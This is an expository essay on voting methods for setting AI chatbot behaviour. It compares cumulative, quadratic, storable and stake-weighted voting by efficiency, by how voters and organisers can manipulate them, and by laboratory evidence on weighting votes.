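4p / 2a = 3p / 2b, so a / b = 4 / 3

With 25 credits, the voter buys four votes on A for 16 credits and three on B for 9. The expected gain is 25p, compared with 20p for five votes on A alone.

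Other prices also make people spread their votes, but not in proportion to their stakes. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, show that if v votes cost v to the power k, the number of votes a person casts is proportional to their stake raised to the power 1/(k−1). When k is 1.1, the voter casts almost 18 votes on A for each vote on B, although A matters only a third more. When k is 3, the ratio is about 1.15. As k grows further, the ratio approaches 1 and everyone casts nearly the same number of votes, as under one-person-one-vote. The ratio matches the stakes only when k is 2. Lalley and Weyl prove that the quadratic price is the only one under which the option with the greatest total value always wins, provided that all voters see the same chance of being decisive and value credits equally.

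For example, in a group of five, three people have stakes of 4 on question A and 3 on question B, and the other two have stakes of 3 on A and 4 on B. On B, the three want No and the two want Yes. No is better because the three would gain 9 in total and the two would lose 8. With seven cumulative votes each, the three put everything on A and the two put everything on B, so Yes wins on B by 14 to 0. But with 25 quadratic credits each, No wins by 9 to 8, and it would also win under one-person-one-vote.

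### When the chance of being decisive varies

In real votes, some questions are closer than others. Suppose one vote has a 2% chance of deciding question A and a 3% chance of deciding B. For the voter with stakes of 4 and 3, a vote is now worth 0.08 on A and 0.09 on B. Under cumulative voting, all seven votes move to B, the question the voter cares about less. Under quadratic voting, the ratio of votes on A to votes on B changes from 4:3 to 8:9, so the voter casts about 3.3 votes on A and 3.7 on B. Neither ballot accurately reflects how strongly the voter cares, but the quadratic one changes much less.

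These chances differ between the questions but stay the same however many votes the voter casts. Mixed ballots make sense under cumulative voting when each extra vote is less likely to matter than the one before, as often happens in a small group. Suppose the voter thinks the other side is equally likely to lead by zero, one, two or three votes on each question, and must beat that lead to win. Each of the first four votes on a question raises the chance of winning it by 25 percentage points, and a fifth adds nothing. The voter should therefore put four votes on A and the remaining three on B.

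This ballot matches stakes of 4 and 3, but a voter with stakes of 4 and 1 should cast it too. An organiser who sees mixed cumulative ballots therefore can't conclude that voters are reporting how much they care, because they may instead be guessing how many votes they need.

A similar effect can spread votes out in larger groups. If everyone puts their votes on the same popular question, the margin there becomes harder to predict and a single vote is less likely to decide it. Some people can then do better by moving their votes to a neglected question.

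### Storable votes

The economist Alessandra Casella introduced storable votes for committees in 2005. Members can save a vote for a later decision, so they compare the value of using it now with its expected value later. Casella found that storable votes usually produce a higher expected total benefit than one-person-one-vote, although they don't always produce the best decision.

The gain from storable votes is easiest to see when two people disagree on two decisions. One has stakes of 4 and 1, the other has stakes of 1 and 4, and a coin toss settles ties. With one vote each per decision, they tie on both, and each person's expected gain is 2.5. With storable votes, each person casts both votes on the decision they care about more, wins it and gains 4. If both care more about the same decision, they tie on both decisions and are no worse off than with one vote per decision.

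Small groups with an odd number of members can be an exception if they make only a few decisions. In a group of three, overruling the majority is worthwhile only if the dissenter's stake is greater than the other two's combined. If stakes are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, this happens one time in six. A member who saves up votes can therefore overrule the other two even when those two together have more at stake.

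In another version, each person has one ordinary vote on every question and a single bonus vote to add to any one of them. Suppose three people out of seven agree on a question that is their top priority, and all three add their bonus votes, for a total of six. The other four people cast four ordinary votes, so the minority wins if at most one of the four adds a bonus vote. If two do, the result is a tie.

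### Lalley and Weyl's efficiency theorem

The calculation for quadratic voting assumed that everyone has the same chance of being decisive. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) shows that this is not strictly true when people choose their votes in response to one another, but proves that quadratic voting still works well in large groups.

In the model, people choose between two options and buy votes with money at the quadratic price. Each person knows the dollar value they place on their preferred option. These values are independent draws from a single bounded distribution that everyone knows. Everyone buys the number of votes that gives them the best expected result. The model also smooths the outcome near a tie, so that a tiny change in the vote total cannot suddenly reverse it.

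Lalley and Weyl measure inefficiency on a scale from 0, when the group always makes the decision worth most in total, to 1, when it always makes the opposite decision. They prove that the expected inefficiency approaches 0 as the group grows.

If the average value is zero, so that the two sides are balanced before anyone draws a value, people buy votes almost exactly in proportion to their values. The number of votes each person buys falls only slowly as the group grows. With 10,000 times as many voters, a person with the same value buys about a tenth as many votes.

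If one side, say Yes, is ahead on average, its total margin settles near a fixed number of votes however large the group becomes, and most people buy only a tiny fraction of a vote. The margin can't be too small, because many opponents would then each find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to reverse the result alone. Where the outcome changes sharply near a tie, the margin settles at a level where only someone almost as strongly opposed as possible would do this. Lalley and Weyl call such a person an extremist. An extremist can impose the worse decision on everyone, but doubling the size of a large group roughly halves the chance that it contains one.

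The assumptions are demanding, especially for votes on AI. They require that voters' values are independent, so a news story about a chatbot can't unexpectedly push many voters in the same direction, and that the distribution of values is known, so people can judge how close the vote will be. *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (Weyl, 2015) relaxes several assumptions, using approximations instead of full proofs, and finds that this usually makes quadratic voting less efficient, but only slightly in plausible cases. Lalley and Weyl's 2018 paper reports numerical work on smaller groups, in which quadratic voting rarely lost more than a few per cent of the possible benefit, while one-person-one-vote could lose nearly all of it.

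### Replacing money with equal credits

The theorem measures value by what people are willing to pay, which depends on their wealth. Suppose a rule would benefit two people equally, but the richer one can offer $400 for it and the other only $100. The richer person would buy four times as many votes. This matters less if rich and poor people have the same mix of opinions, because the extra votes strengthen both sides equally. If opinions divide by wealth, a rich minority can defeat a poorer majority with more at stake. Lalley and Weyl accept that a method that depends on real money may be unjust where wealth is unequal, and their 2018 model uses credits instead.

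Equal credits remove the advantage of wealth, but they also remove the common scale that the theorem relies on. A voter with a fixed budget of credits and no other use for them will spend them all. The number of votes on each question then depends only on how that question compares with the others on the ballot:

votes on a question = √(credits) × stake on that question / √(sum of squared stakes on all questions)

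Multiplying all of someone's stakes by ten does not change this number, so a person with stakes of 40 and 30 casts the same ballot as one with stakes of 4 and 3. No wins by 8 votes to 4 if the first person wants Yes on A and two people with the smaller stakes want No. The two gain 8 units in total, and the first person loses 40.

In a large group, differences in how much people care overall tend to cancel out if they are unrelated to which side people take. They are a serious problem when the people with the most at stake on every question all want the same thing. For example, blind users may depend on a chatbot for many daily tasks and have large stakes in almost every question about how it describes images. Equal credits give them no more influence across the whole ballot than people who occasionally use the chatbot for fun.

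Lalley and Weyl's credit model avoids this problem partly by choosing a different standard. It assumes that voters face many small decisions and can save credits for later ones, so each credit has a steady value to its owner. It also assumes that society considers the distribution of credits fair, and it defines the best decision as the one with the greatest total value measured in credits. By that standard, the blind user's credits count the same as anyone else's, even if that user has much more at stake. This may be an acceptable idea of fairness, but it differs from maximizing total benefit.

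### Weights in proportion to stake

Weighted voting could make up for these differences if an organiser knew people's stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that power in any decision should be proportional to stake. Their argument from equal respect has four steps:

1. Democratic institutions should give everyone's interests equal consideration.
2. Equal votes do this when a decision affects everyone about equally.
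3. When a decision affects some people far more than others, equal votes let the least affected overrule the most affected.
4. Votes should therefore carry more weight when the voter has more at stake.

The third step is the most controversial. In *Authority, Equality and Democracy*, Marmor argues that fairness requires an equal distribution of political power, and that deliberation and decisions need different kinds of equality. A defender of equal votes could say that people with more at stake should get more attention during discussion but still have one vote each, like everyone else. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would reply that being heard does little for people if a majority who are barely affected then outvote them.

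Their second argument is that people should control their own lives. If a decision affects only one person, that person should make it, and if it affects several, those it affects most should have more say. This supports leaving some questions about AI off the ballot. For example, users can choose a voice assistant's speaking speed in the settings if it affects no one else.

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, also base stake weights on personal autonomy. In their example, three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to a different person, who wants it, and very little to the other two, who oppose it. All three proposals fail under equal votes and pass under stake weights. They would also pass under quadratic or cumulative votes if each person spent their budget on the proposal that mattered most to them, without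 the organiser having to measure anyone's stake. Stake weights have a clear advantage only when some people have more at stake overall than others.

Suppose people vote between two options, everyone votes for the one that serves their interests better, and each vote has a weight equal to the difference in benefit between the options for that voter. The side with more weight then has more to gain in total, so the winning option always has the greater total benefit.

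These weights also prevent majority cycles, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose three people decide how a chatbot should respond to questions about medication, and the options benefit them as follows.

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 10 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Brief answer | 9 | 5 | 0 | 14 |
| Refer to a pharmacist | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

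With equal votes, the full answer beats the brief one, the brief answer beats a referral, and a referral beats the full answer, each by 2 to 1, so no option beats both of the others. With stake weights, the brief answer beats the full one by 5 to 3 and a referral by 10 to 3, and the full answer beats a referral by 10 to 5. This ranking matches the order of the totals. The weights have to change for each pair of options. Person 1, for example, has a weight of 1 when choosing between a full and a brief answer, but 9 when choosing between a brief answer and a referral.

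Brighouse and Fleurbaey can also give priority to people who are worse off by counting the same improvement for more when the person receiving it has less.

### Measuring stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that measuring everyone's stakes would not make a vote unnecessary, because an organiser could know how much a decision matters to someone without knowing which option is better for them. For example, a developer may know that the wording of image descriptions matters more to blind users than to others and still not know which wording they prefer.

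However, errors in the weights can reverse a result. In the nine-voter example, this happens if an organiser sets the weight at 2.5 when the true stake is 1.8. Rough weights are safer when the difference in stakes is large and obvious.

An organiser also has to decide what counts as an interest. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would take the answer from a theory of social justice. Angell and Huseby object that people disagree about justice and should settle such disagreements democratically, which they can't do if their voting weights already depend on one theory. This is a real difficulty, but Angell and Huseby's own method faces a version of it, because someone has to judge how important one user's interest in privacy is compared with another user's interest in a more helpful assistant.

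They also claim that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's method could give more weight to a slightly disadvantaged person whom a decision barely affects than to a better-off person whose life plans depend on it. This seems to be a misreading. In Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem, a person's weight depends on how much the decision changes their situation, so someone it barely affects will normally have a small weight even if they are worse off.

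Weighting votes by stake could also give wealthy people more influence, because people with more property may have more interests that a decision could affect. Angell and Huseby reply that a large sum of money need not mean a large stake. A billionaire could lose millions on an investment and still have less at stake than a few poor people who would lose a place their way of life depends on. They accept that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people. They also mention that collecting the information needed for the weights might invade people's privacy.

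Brighouse and Fleurbaey think their principle is compatible with equal votes in national elections, where citizens' stakes are roughly equal. They point out that such elections already use unequal weights, since citizens have one vote each and foreigners have none. They reject extra votes for expertise, because knowing more doesn't give anyone the right to represent other people's interests. Experts can still influence a decision by persuading others.

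### Ethical objections to counting intensity

Some objections to quadratic voting apply mainly to the version that uses money. *Impartiality and Democracy* describes two common objections to vote trading: it puts poor people at a greater political disadvantage, and there is something wrong with selling a vote at all. The paper notes that quadratic and storable votes usually rely on credits, so they differ considerably from exchanging votes for money. If everyone has equal credits and nobody can sell them, voters gain influence on one question by giving up influence on another, and they cannot buy more influence with money.

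Another objection is that people should have equal power over each decision. *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision-making* starts from the premise that each person's opinion should have equal weight, which it says political theorists widely see as the defining feature of democracy. Supporters can reply that equal credits also treat people equally, but across the whole ballot rather than on each decision.

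The philosophers Goodin and Tanasoca defend a similar idea, in which everyone has the same total voting power and can divide it among all the decisions that affect them. Angell and Huseby object that this treats equal voting power as valuable in itself, when its purpose is to give people control over their lives. A person affected by many decisions has to spread the same power more thinly. With 100 quadratic credits, someone who cares about one question can cast ten votes on it, but someone who cares equally about ten questions can cast only about 3.2 on each. If the second person has a disability that makes all ten questions important, equal budgets put them at a disadvantage on every one.

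Some strong preferences may not deserve extra influence. For example, a few people might put all their credits into making a chatbot insult a minority. Quadratic voting limits their influence but still counts their votes. Angell and Huseby assume that any reasonable version of their principle would exclude interests in harming others. An organiser could do the same by keeping such proposals off the ballot, but someone would then have to judge proposals before the vote.

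Weak preferences can also be a poor guide to how much a question affects someone. Brighouse and Fleurbaey mention women who support decisions that keep them in a subordinate position, and ask how a democracy should respond. People who have learned to expect poor treatment may spend few credits on a question that affects them greatly. Weighting votes by stake could give them more influence, but wouldn't stop them from voting for an option that harms them.

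Another worry is that people should vote for what is best for everyone, and that a budget of credits encourages them to think about which results they personally want most. Brighouse and Fleurbaey are less concerned about the opposite problem, in which people care about the social good as well as their own interests. They think this would usually strengthen the majority for the better option. With equal credits, such voters can also spend their credits on a question that matters mainly to someone else.

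## How each method can be manipulated in theory

Most of the results so far concern voters who act alone, under rules that nobody has manipulated. A vote on AI behaviour may attract companies, campaigners and users with good reasons to manipulate it. They might coordinate their ballots, open extra accounts, influence whoever sets the weights or choose which questions go on the ballot.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

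Almost any method of choosing among three or more options sometimes rewards strategic voting. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved this for methods that don't involve chance. Under any such method, if voters rank the options and at least three can win, either one person dictates the result or some voter will sometimes do better by misstating their ranking.

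Suppose each person has one vote on whether a chatbot should answer medication questions fully, answer them briefly, or refer the user to a pharmacist. If the brief answer and the referral are tied for the lead, someone who prefers the full answer does better to vote for whichever of those two they like more.

The theorem does not apply to a majority vote on a single yes/no question, because such a vote has only two possible results. A person who wants Yes can never help it by voting No or abstaining. Separate majority votes on several questions are also safe from manipulation if nobody's opinion on one question depends on the result of another. They are not safe if, for example, someone wants a voice assistant to imitate accents only if it also deletes its recordings quickly, because that person has to guess the result of the vote on recordings to decide how to vote on accents.

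Vote budgets link the questions even when people's opinions on them are unconnected, because a vote used on one question is no longer available for the others. Three yes/no questions have eight possible combinations of results. Gibbard's proof rests on a more general theorem that also covers these ballots, so a voter's best ballot can depend on what other people do.

The theorem doesn't show how often voters get such opportunities or whether they would recognise them. A strategic vote can backfire if too many or too few like-minded people cast the same vote. But Slinko and White (2008), in *Is It Ever Safe to Vote Strategically?*, prove that under any ranked method the theorem covers, a voter will sometimes have a strategic vote that might help and can't hurt, no matter how many like-minded people cast it.

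### Cumulative voting as a guessing game

In the nine-voter example, the No side wins question A, on regional accents, by 9 to 6 under cumulative voting, because the three opponents put all their votes there while the six supporters spread theirs over A, B and C. If each supporter moves a second vote to A, the Yes side wins by 12 to 9, but they have only six votes left for B and C together.

The three lose nothing by doing this if they care only about A. But if they also disagree with the six about B and C, each group has to guess what the other will do.

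| | The three put 9 votes on A | The three put 5 votes on B and 4 on C |
|---|---|---|
| The six put 6 votes on each question | The three win A | The six win all three |
| The six put 12 votes on A and 3 each on B and C | The six win all three | The three win B and C |

In every cell, one group would do better by changing its ballots. The same is true of any other way of dividing the votes. The six have 18 votes to divide among three questions, so at least one question gets six or fewer. If the three know which one, they can win it with their nine votes. If the six know how the three will vote, they can outvote them by one on every question, using only 12 of their 18 votes. An organiser who publishes running totals therefore gives a large advantage to whichever group votes last.

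The six also have to coordinate. They need only four people to move a second vote to A to win 10–9. If two people move, Yes still loses 9–8, and the group has weakened its position on B and C without winning A. If all six move, two of the votes are wasted. Slinko and White call these errors strategic undershooting and overshooting.

### Winning one of several seats

Cumulative voting is more predictable when people choose several winners from one list, such as five principles for a chatbot's constitution or five members of a panel. A group is guaranteed one of k seats if it makes up more than 1/(k + 1) of the voters and every member gives all their votes to the same candidate. That candidate then has more than 1/(k + 1) of the votes, and k other candidates can't each have as many because the total would exceed 100%. The nineteenth-century lawyer Henry Droop used this argument when discussing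 cumulative voting, as Janson (2018) notes in *Thresholds quantifying proportionality criteria for election methods*.

FairVote's *Victory Thresholds of Representation* lists the resulting shares. A group needs more than 50% of the votes to be sure of winning the only seat, more than 25% for one of three seats, 16.7% for one of five and 9.1% for one of ten. To be sure of m of the k seats, it needs more than m/(k + 1) of the votes and must divide them evenly among exactly m candidates.

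Under cumulative voting, a group can lose seats by spreading its votes over too many candidates. Suppose 100 people with five votes each fill five seats. A group of 34 can guarantee itself two seats by giving two candidates 85 votes each. If it splits its votes evenly among three candidates instead, each gets about 57, and the other 66 people can take every seat by giving five candidates 66 votes each.

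Majorities can make the same mistake. If 60 of the 100 people spread their 300 votes evenly over five candidates, each candidate gets 60. The other 40 people can give three candidates about 67 votes each and win three of the five seats.

Glasser (1959), in *Game Theory and Cumulative Voting for Corporate Directors*, analyses cumulative voting by shareholders as a game. A shareholder's safest strategy is to divide votes among candidates in the way that guarantees the most seats, whatever opponents do. Glasser notes that books on business organisation already contained equivalent rules. Large shareholders can apply such a rule easily because each controls many votes. Thousands of chatbot users with a shared interest may not know how many they are or whom the others support, so cumulative voting favours groups that already have an organiser.

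### Trading votes under quadratic voting

Quadratic voting gives people a different reason to coordinate. Suppose two allies have nine credits each. One cares only about question A and the other only about question B. If they act alone, each casts three votes on their own question. If both put 4.5 credits on each question, each casts about 2.12 votes on A and 2.12 on B, so each question gets about 4.24 votes instead of three. Both gain because each additional vote a person casts on a question uses more credits than the last.

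Yu, Gao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* that two such allies each gain a factor of √2. They studied Optimism, a blockchain project in which selected voters divide money among software projects. These voters couldn't split their votes among several accounts, but they could still gain by trading votes. If nine allies each care about a different question, the same trade gives every question nine votes instead of three. Such trades gain nothing under cumulative voting, because a vote uses the same amount of the budget whoever casts it.

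The trade harms people who have no ally. An opponent who cares just as much about A but acts alone casts three votes and loses to the pair's 4.24. The ballots also mislead, because both allies appear to care equally about A and B.

*Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) shows that even people on opposite sides of a question can help each other by cancelling their opposing votes. If one person plans to cast three votes for Yes and another two for No, the first could agree to cast only one and the second none. Their combined effect is still one vote for Yes, but the first person saves eight credits and the second saves four, which they can use on other questions. The paper also gives a general condition under which people can swap votes on different questions so that nobody spends more and at least one person spends less. Georgescu and colleagues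 expect almost all practical votes to meet it.

Some kinds of collusion are less of a threat when voters have equal credits than when they buy votes with money. Weyl considers a secret group of people on the same side who buy votes with their own money. Each member's votes also benefit the others, so members buy more votes than they would alone. He estimates that only three to seven people with extreme views could be enough to matter in a Californian referendum. If the group must also be stable, so that no member gains by leaving, one of his calculations requires nearly 100 people.

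With nine free credits each, a few extremists who care only about A gain nothing by pooling their credits, because each of them would put all nine on A anyway. They can gain only by trading with people who care about something else or by recruiting people who don't care.

Allies also have a reason to cheat each other. If one keeps the deal and the other secretly puts all nine credits on A, A gets about 5.1 votes and B only 2.1. Georgescu and colleagues therefore see complete secrecy as the main defence. Voters must be unable to prove how they voted, even if they want to. If the organiser only keeps ballots private, allies could still show each other theirs. Without proof, deals between strangers are risky, but friends or members of an organisation may trust each other anyway.

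People disagree about whether organisers should try to prevent such deals. In *Quadratic voting and collusion*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant argues that open alliances are not collusion, citing the Teamsters trade union's alliance with the civil rights movement. *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (2021) describes collusion as apparently unavoidable in voting and compares it to forming a political party. Alliances are a normal part of democracy, and people trade support under one-person-one-vote too. But the case for quadratic voting depends on ballots showing how much each person cares, and an alliance weakens that case even if its members are open about it.

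### Fake identities

The same arithmetic makes fake accounts effective. Someone who divides nine credits among nine accounts can buy one vote with each, for a total of nine votes instead of the three that a single account could buy. In general, dividing a quadratic voting budget equally among n accounts multiplies the votes by √n.

This attack works only if people can move their credits between accounts. Another attack is to open extra accounts that each receive a full budget, which works against every method that treats accounts equally. The table shows how many votes one person can cast on a single question.

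| Method | One account | Nine accounts sharing one budget | Nine accounts with a full budget each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-person-one-vote | 1 | Not possible | 9 |
| Cumulative voting, nine votes | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| Quadratic voting, nine credits | 3 | 9 | 27 |

If a developer gives every new account free credits, one person can open several accounts to collect more of them. The developer can prevent attacks that rely on transferring credits by banning transfers, but it still has to check that each person has only one account. Transfer attacks are a particular problem for online organisations known as DAOs, whose members vote with digital tokens that they can buy and move freely.

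Charging for each account doesn't stop attackers from gaining votes by splitting their tokens across accounts. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos et al., 2026) studies attackers who pay to create accounts and vote with them. Under quadratic voting, an attacker's best plan is to put as many tokens in each account as the account costs. If an account costs one token, an attacker with 100 tokens can open 50 accounts with one token in each and cast 50 votes, while an honest voter with 100 tokens in one account casts 10. With 10,000 tokens, the attacker casts 5,000 votes and the honest voter 100. Quadrupling the cost of an account only halves the attacker's votes.

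The attacker's votes therefore grow in proportion to their wealth, which quadratic voting is supposed to prevent, while honest voters still pay the rising price. Bennett and colleagues prove a similar result for any rule that bases voting power only on the number of tokens in an account. They also recalculated the votes on the ten most recent proposals in each of five DAOs as if they had used quadratic voting. For one of these DAOs, Uniswap, they estimate that an attacker could win a vote on $300 million for about $75,000. The same amount spent through a single account would buy about 1/259 of the votes needed.

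A fee that rose steeply with each extra account could stop this, but only if the organiser knew which accounts belonged to the same person. *New Online Communities* (2023) proposes using machine learning to find fake identities from voting patterns. This might catch careless attackers, but people who sincerely agree also vote alike. An organiser who relied on voting patterns alone could therefore silence a real minority.

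### Bribery

Buying a result can be cheaper under quadratic voting than under one-person-one-vote. In the example with nine voters who have nine credits each, Yes wins on A by 10.4 to 9. If someone pays one of the six Yes voters to leave A blank, Yes falls to 8.7 and No wins. The bribed voter can spend the freed credits on B and C, so they may accept a small payment. Under one-person-one-vote, the briber would have to pay four Yes voters to abstain or two to switch sides.

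*DAO Decentralization* (2023) compares quadratic voting with one vote per token. Quadratic voting gives small accounts more influence for their size, so a briber can buy the result for less if the owners still sell their votes for the same price. But owners who take the vote seriously may ask for more, because their votes are now more likely to change the result. The effect therefore depends on the community. People who answer a developer's survey in a few minutes and expect little to come of it might sell their votes cheaply.

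Bribery is also harder when voters can't prove how they voted, because the briber can't check what they paid for. This doesn't stop a briber from buying someone's login details and voting in their place.

### Discounts for people who vote together

Another proposed defence is to give less weight to support from people who are closely connected. *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding* (Miller, Weyl and Erichsen, 2023) examines such discounts for quadratic funding, a related method in which a sponsor tops up donations and many small donors attract more money than one large donor. The discounts are meant to give a project more money if its supporters come from different groups.

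Designing a good discount is difficult. Two of the earlier proposals the paper examined, Pairwise Discounting and Cluster Match, failed its test for resistance to collusion. A third, Offset Match, sometimes took a person's donation without increasing the project's funding. The paper's own proposal, Connection-Oriented Cluster Match, passed several versions of the test.

These results concern funding, and applying the idea to votes on AI values would raise a further problem. Miller and colleagues note that there is no mathematical difference between people who plan to act together and people whose social ties naturally lead them to do so. The three No voters in the example all speak with regional accents and may well belong to the same community. If an organiser treated them as one person with 27 credits, they would have about 5.2 votes instead of 9. The discount would penalise them for sharing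 the experience that makes the question matter to them.

Adjusting ballots for group membership would turn quadratic voting into a form of weighted voting, because a ballot's weight would depend on the organiser's view of who belongs to which group. People could then gain by hiding their connections or by persuading the organiser that their opponents are connected.

### Capturing the weights

If an organiser sets the weights before a yes/no vote, voters still have no reason to misstate their views unless their weight is negative, in which case voting for the other side helps their own. Anyone who wants to change the result will therefore try to influence the weights.

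In the nine-voter example, an organiser could defend a weight of either 1.9 or 2.5 for the three most affected people. Yes wins at 1.9 and No wins at 2.5, so an organiser who knows roughly how people will vote can choose the result by choosing the weight. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns of this danger in the design of AI systems that follow society's values. Designers could work out which of the ethically defensible ways of combining people's values would give them the result they want, and choose that one. Outsiders might also hack the system or deceive the people who run it.

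Organisers can also manipulate the result by choosing between equal votes and a vote budget, but weights give them far more options. Setting the weights before writing the questions would make this harder, although an organiser can often predict which groups will disagree.

Voters can also lie to get a higher weight. If two of the six Yes voters falsely claim to speak with regional accents and get a weight of 2.5, Yes wins by 9 to 7.5. If the organiser believes everyone, all nine people can claim the higher weight, which makes the votes equal again. Stake is especially hard to check because much of the evidence comes from the person who would benefit. There is more evidence of expertise, such as degrees and test results, but people can buy false credentials or train for the test. Under weights based on past accuracy, someone could answer minor questions carefully for months to gain influence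 over the one question they want to win.

### Controlling the agenda

Under a vote budget, whoever writes the questions can change a result without altering any ballots. The economist Robin Hanson mentions in *Collusion In Quadratic Voting* that quadratic voting could make agenda-setting more important. The nine-voter example shows three ways the question writer can change a result.

The first is to add questions. Under quadratic voting, Yes wins on A when the six spread their credits evenly over three questions. If the organiser adds two more questions that only the six care about, each of the six has 1.8 credits for A instead of 3. Yes then gets about 8 votes and No wins, although nobody has changed their mind about accents.

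Splitting a question has the opposite effect here. Suppose the organiser uses cumulative voting, under which No wins on A, but replaces A with separate questions about accents in jokes, stories and ordinary answers. The three objectors' votes, divided equally among the new questions, now come to three on each. If the six spread their 18 votes evenly over all five questions, they put an average of 3.6 on each, so Yes wins all three new questions. This works only if the six treat each part as a full question. If they still put only six votes on accents, No wins every part by 3 to 2.

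The organiser can also combine questions. If A and B become a single package, each of the six might put two cumulative votes on the package and one on C. Yes would then win by 12 to 9, without the six having to coordinate.

Under one-person-one-vote, adding or splitting questions doesn't change the votes on the others, unless people get tired or their opinions on different questions are linked. Bundling several proposals into one vote can still change the result. In Angell and Huseby's example, three proposals are each vital to a different person. All three fail when voted on separately, but they would pass unanimously as a package.

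An organiser can also divide support by adding near-duplicate options. Suppose six people prefer option X, four prefer Y, and the organiser adds an option almost identical to X. If X's supporters divide their support equally between the two versions, Y wins under one-person-one-vote, by 4 to 3, and under cumulative voting. Under quadratic voting with nine credits each, X and its duplicate each get about 12.7 votes and Y gets 12, so one of the two versions still wins. A second duplicate would reduce each version of X to about 10.4 votes and let Y win.

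Georgescu and colleagues prove that adding a duplicate option can't change the winner under quadratic voting, even with fixed budgets, assuming that people don't change their votes for the existing options. That assumption is unrealistic with a fixed budget, because someone who has spent all their credits can support the duplicate only by taking votes away from another option.

Under storable votes, an organiser could also exploit the order of questions by starting with one that provokes a particular group and leaving the important question until that group has used up its votes. Publishing the whole list in advance would prevent such surprises, but the organiser would still decide what is on it.

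### Changing what people value before the vote

Baum argues that research on voting focuses too narrowly on dishonest ballots. He defines manipulation as any action that changes society's combined values to suit the person doing it. This includes changing whose values count, how the organiser measures them, and the values themselves. A government could spread disinformation or force a minority to assimilate. In Baum's most extreme example, someone kills everyone who disagrees with them, and an AI system that follows the values of the living then adopts the killer's. If AI systems ever get a vote, someone could change the result by making many copies of one.

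By Baum's definition, some of this manipulation is good. Teaching ethics and making honest arguments both change people's values. An organiser therefore needs a standard for telling acceptable persuasion from unacceptable. Baum argues that this standard can't come from the vote itself, because the vote depends on values that someone may have manipulated. One of his suggestions is to limit what people's combined values can decide and to use another ethical standard, such as welfare, for the rest. But whoever chose that standard could be biased too.

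No ballot reveals where an opinion came from. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism of AI systems and institutions that rely on people's preferences. For example, a person who puts their career before their relationships looks the same whether they are ambitious or under social pressure. The paper proposes recording more about the values and reasons behind a choice. This might expose some manipulation, but a skilled campaign can give people reasons as well as opinions.

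The nine-voter example suggests that different ballots can be manipulated in different ways, though Baum doesn't compare them. Under one-person-one-vote, a campaign against accents has to get two of the six Yes voters to switch sides or keep four from voting. Making the three opponents angrier doesn't help if they were already going to vote.

Under quadratic voting, the campaign could win by convincing the six that B is urgent, without changing anyone's opinion about accents. If each moves one credit from A to B, Yes falls to about 8.5 votes on A and No wins with 9. Cumulative voting is more vulnerable to campaigns that stir up strong feelings, because someone who goes from one vote on A to three triples their influence there, while going from three quadratic credits to nine increases it by only about 73%.

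Under weighted voting, a campaigner knows to target the voters with the most weight. With weights of 2.5, persuading one of the three heavily weighted voters to switch would reverse No's win on A. Under multiple-vote majority rule, misinformation that makes people confident gains its side extra votes as well as supporters.

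## Laboratory experiments

Researchers use laboratory experiments to see how people actually vote, rather than how they could vote according to a mathematical model. The participants are usually paid student volunteers whose earnings depend on the result of a vote. Because the researchers choose the correct answer, or decide how much each result is worth to each person, they can count how often a group is right, or compare everyone's total earnings with the highest possible total. Nobody can measure either so directly in a real vote on how a chatbot should behave.

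### Confidence in groups of three

The best weight for a voter depends on how likely that voter is to be right. Groups can't observe this, but they can ask how confident each person feels. In one experiment, 21 students in seven groups of three watched rapid streams of 11 to 13 red and blue disks. They judged whether the colours came from a fair coin or from one that gave red 60% of the time. The three members of a group saw different streams from the same coin. Each member gave an answer and a confidence level between 50% and 100%, then the group discussed the case and answered together.

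The researchers also calculated the answer each group would have given by simple majority, and by a vote weighted by the log-odds of each person's stated confidence. The real groups chose the answer that the evidence favoured in 76% of cases. Weighted votes did equally well, and simple majority did so in 67%.

That gap of almost ten percentage points would probably be smaller on ordinary questions, because in half of the cases the researchers had chosen the streams so that one student with strong evidence should outweigh two with weak evidence. The sample was also very small, with only seven groups.

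Confident members had more influence in the discussions, though apparently less than they should have under the formula. By that formula, someone who is 76% confident should count about 29 times as much as someone who is 51% confident and so almost guessing. In the researchers' model of the discussions, the ratio was between nine and ten.

The students' confidence followed the strength of their evidence fairly well, with a correlation of 0.73. They were too confident when the evidence was weak and not confident enough when it was strong. After a stream that justified 54% confidence, they reported 62% on average. This eight-point error is enough to triple the log-odds weight, from 0.16 to 0.49.

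### Choosing the weight of one's own vote

Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and colleagues (2023), in *Weighting Votes, Rule Complexity and Information Aggregation*, let people set their own voting weights, in most versions of the experiment without any discussion. In groups of five or nine, 408 students in Valencia guessed the colour of a triangle. Each student received a private hint and knew how reliable it was, from 55% to 95%. For 20 rounds, the students voted by simple majority and could abstain. For another 20, they could give their chosen colour any number of points from 0 to 20. Unused points did not carry over to other rounds, so the only reason to hold points back was to avoid outvoting someone with a better hint.

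The best weights fall steeply as hints become less reliable. A student with a 95% hint should give 20 points, one with a 75% hint about 7.5, and one with a 60% hint only 2.75. If four students with 60% hints each give 6 points instead, and all disagree with a student who has a 95% hint, they win by 24 to 20, although that student would be right in about 79% of such cases.

*Ballot Richness and Information Aggregation* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and colleagues, 2025) reports that student voters with intermediate information overestimated the importance of their votes. Self-chosen weights still beat simple majority on average, but by less than the theory predicted. A correct group answer earned 100 points, and average earnings under the two methods differed by at most four points in every version of the experiment.

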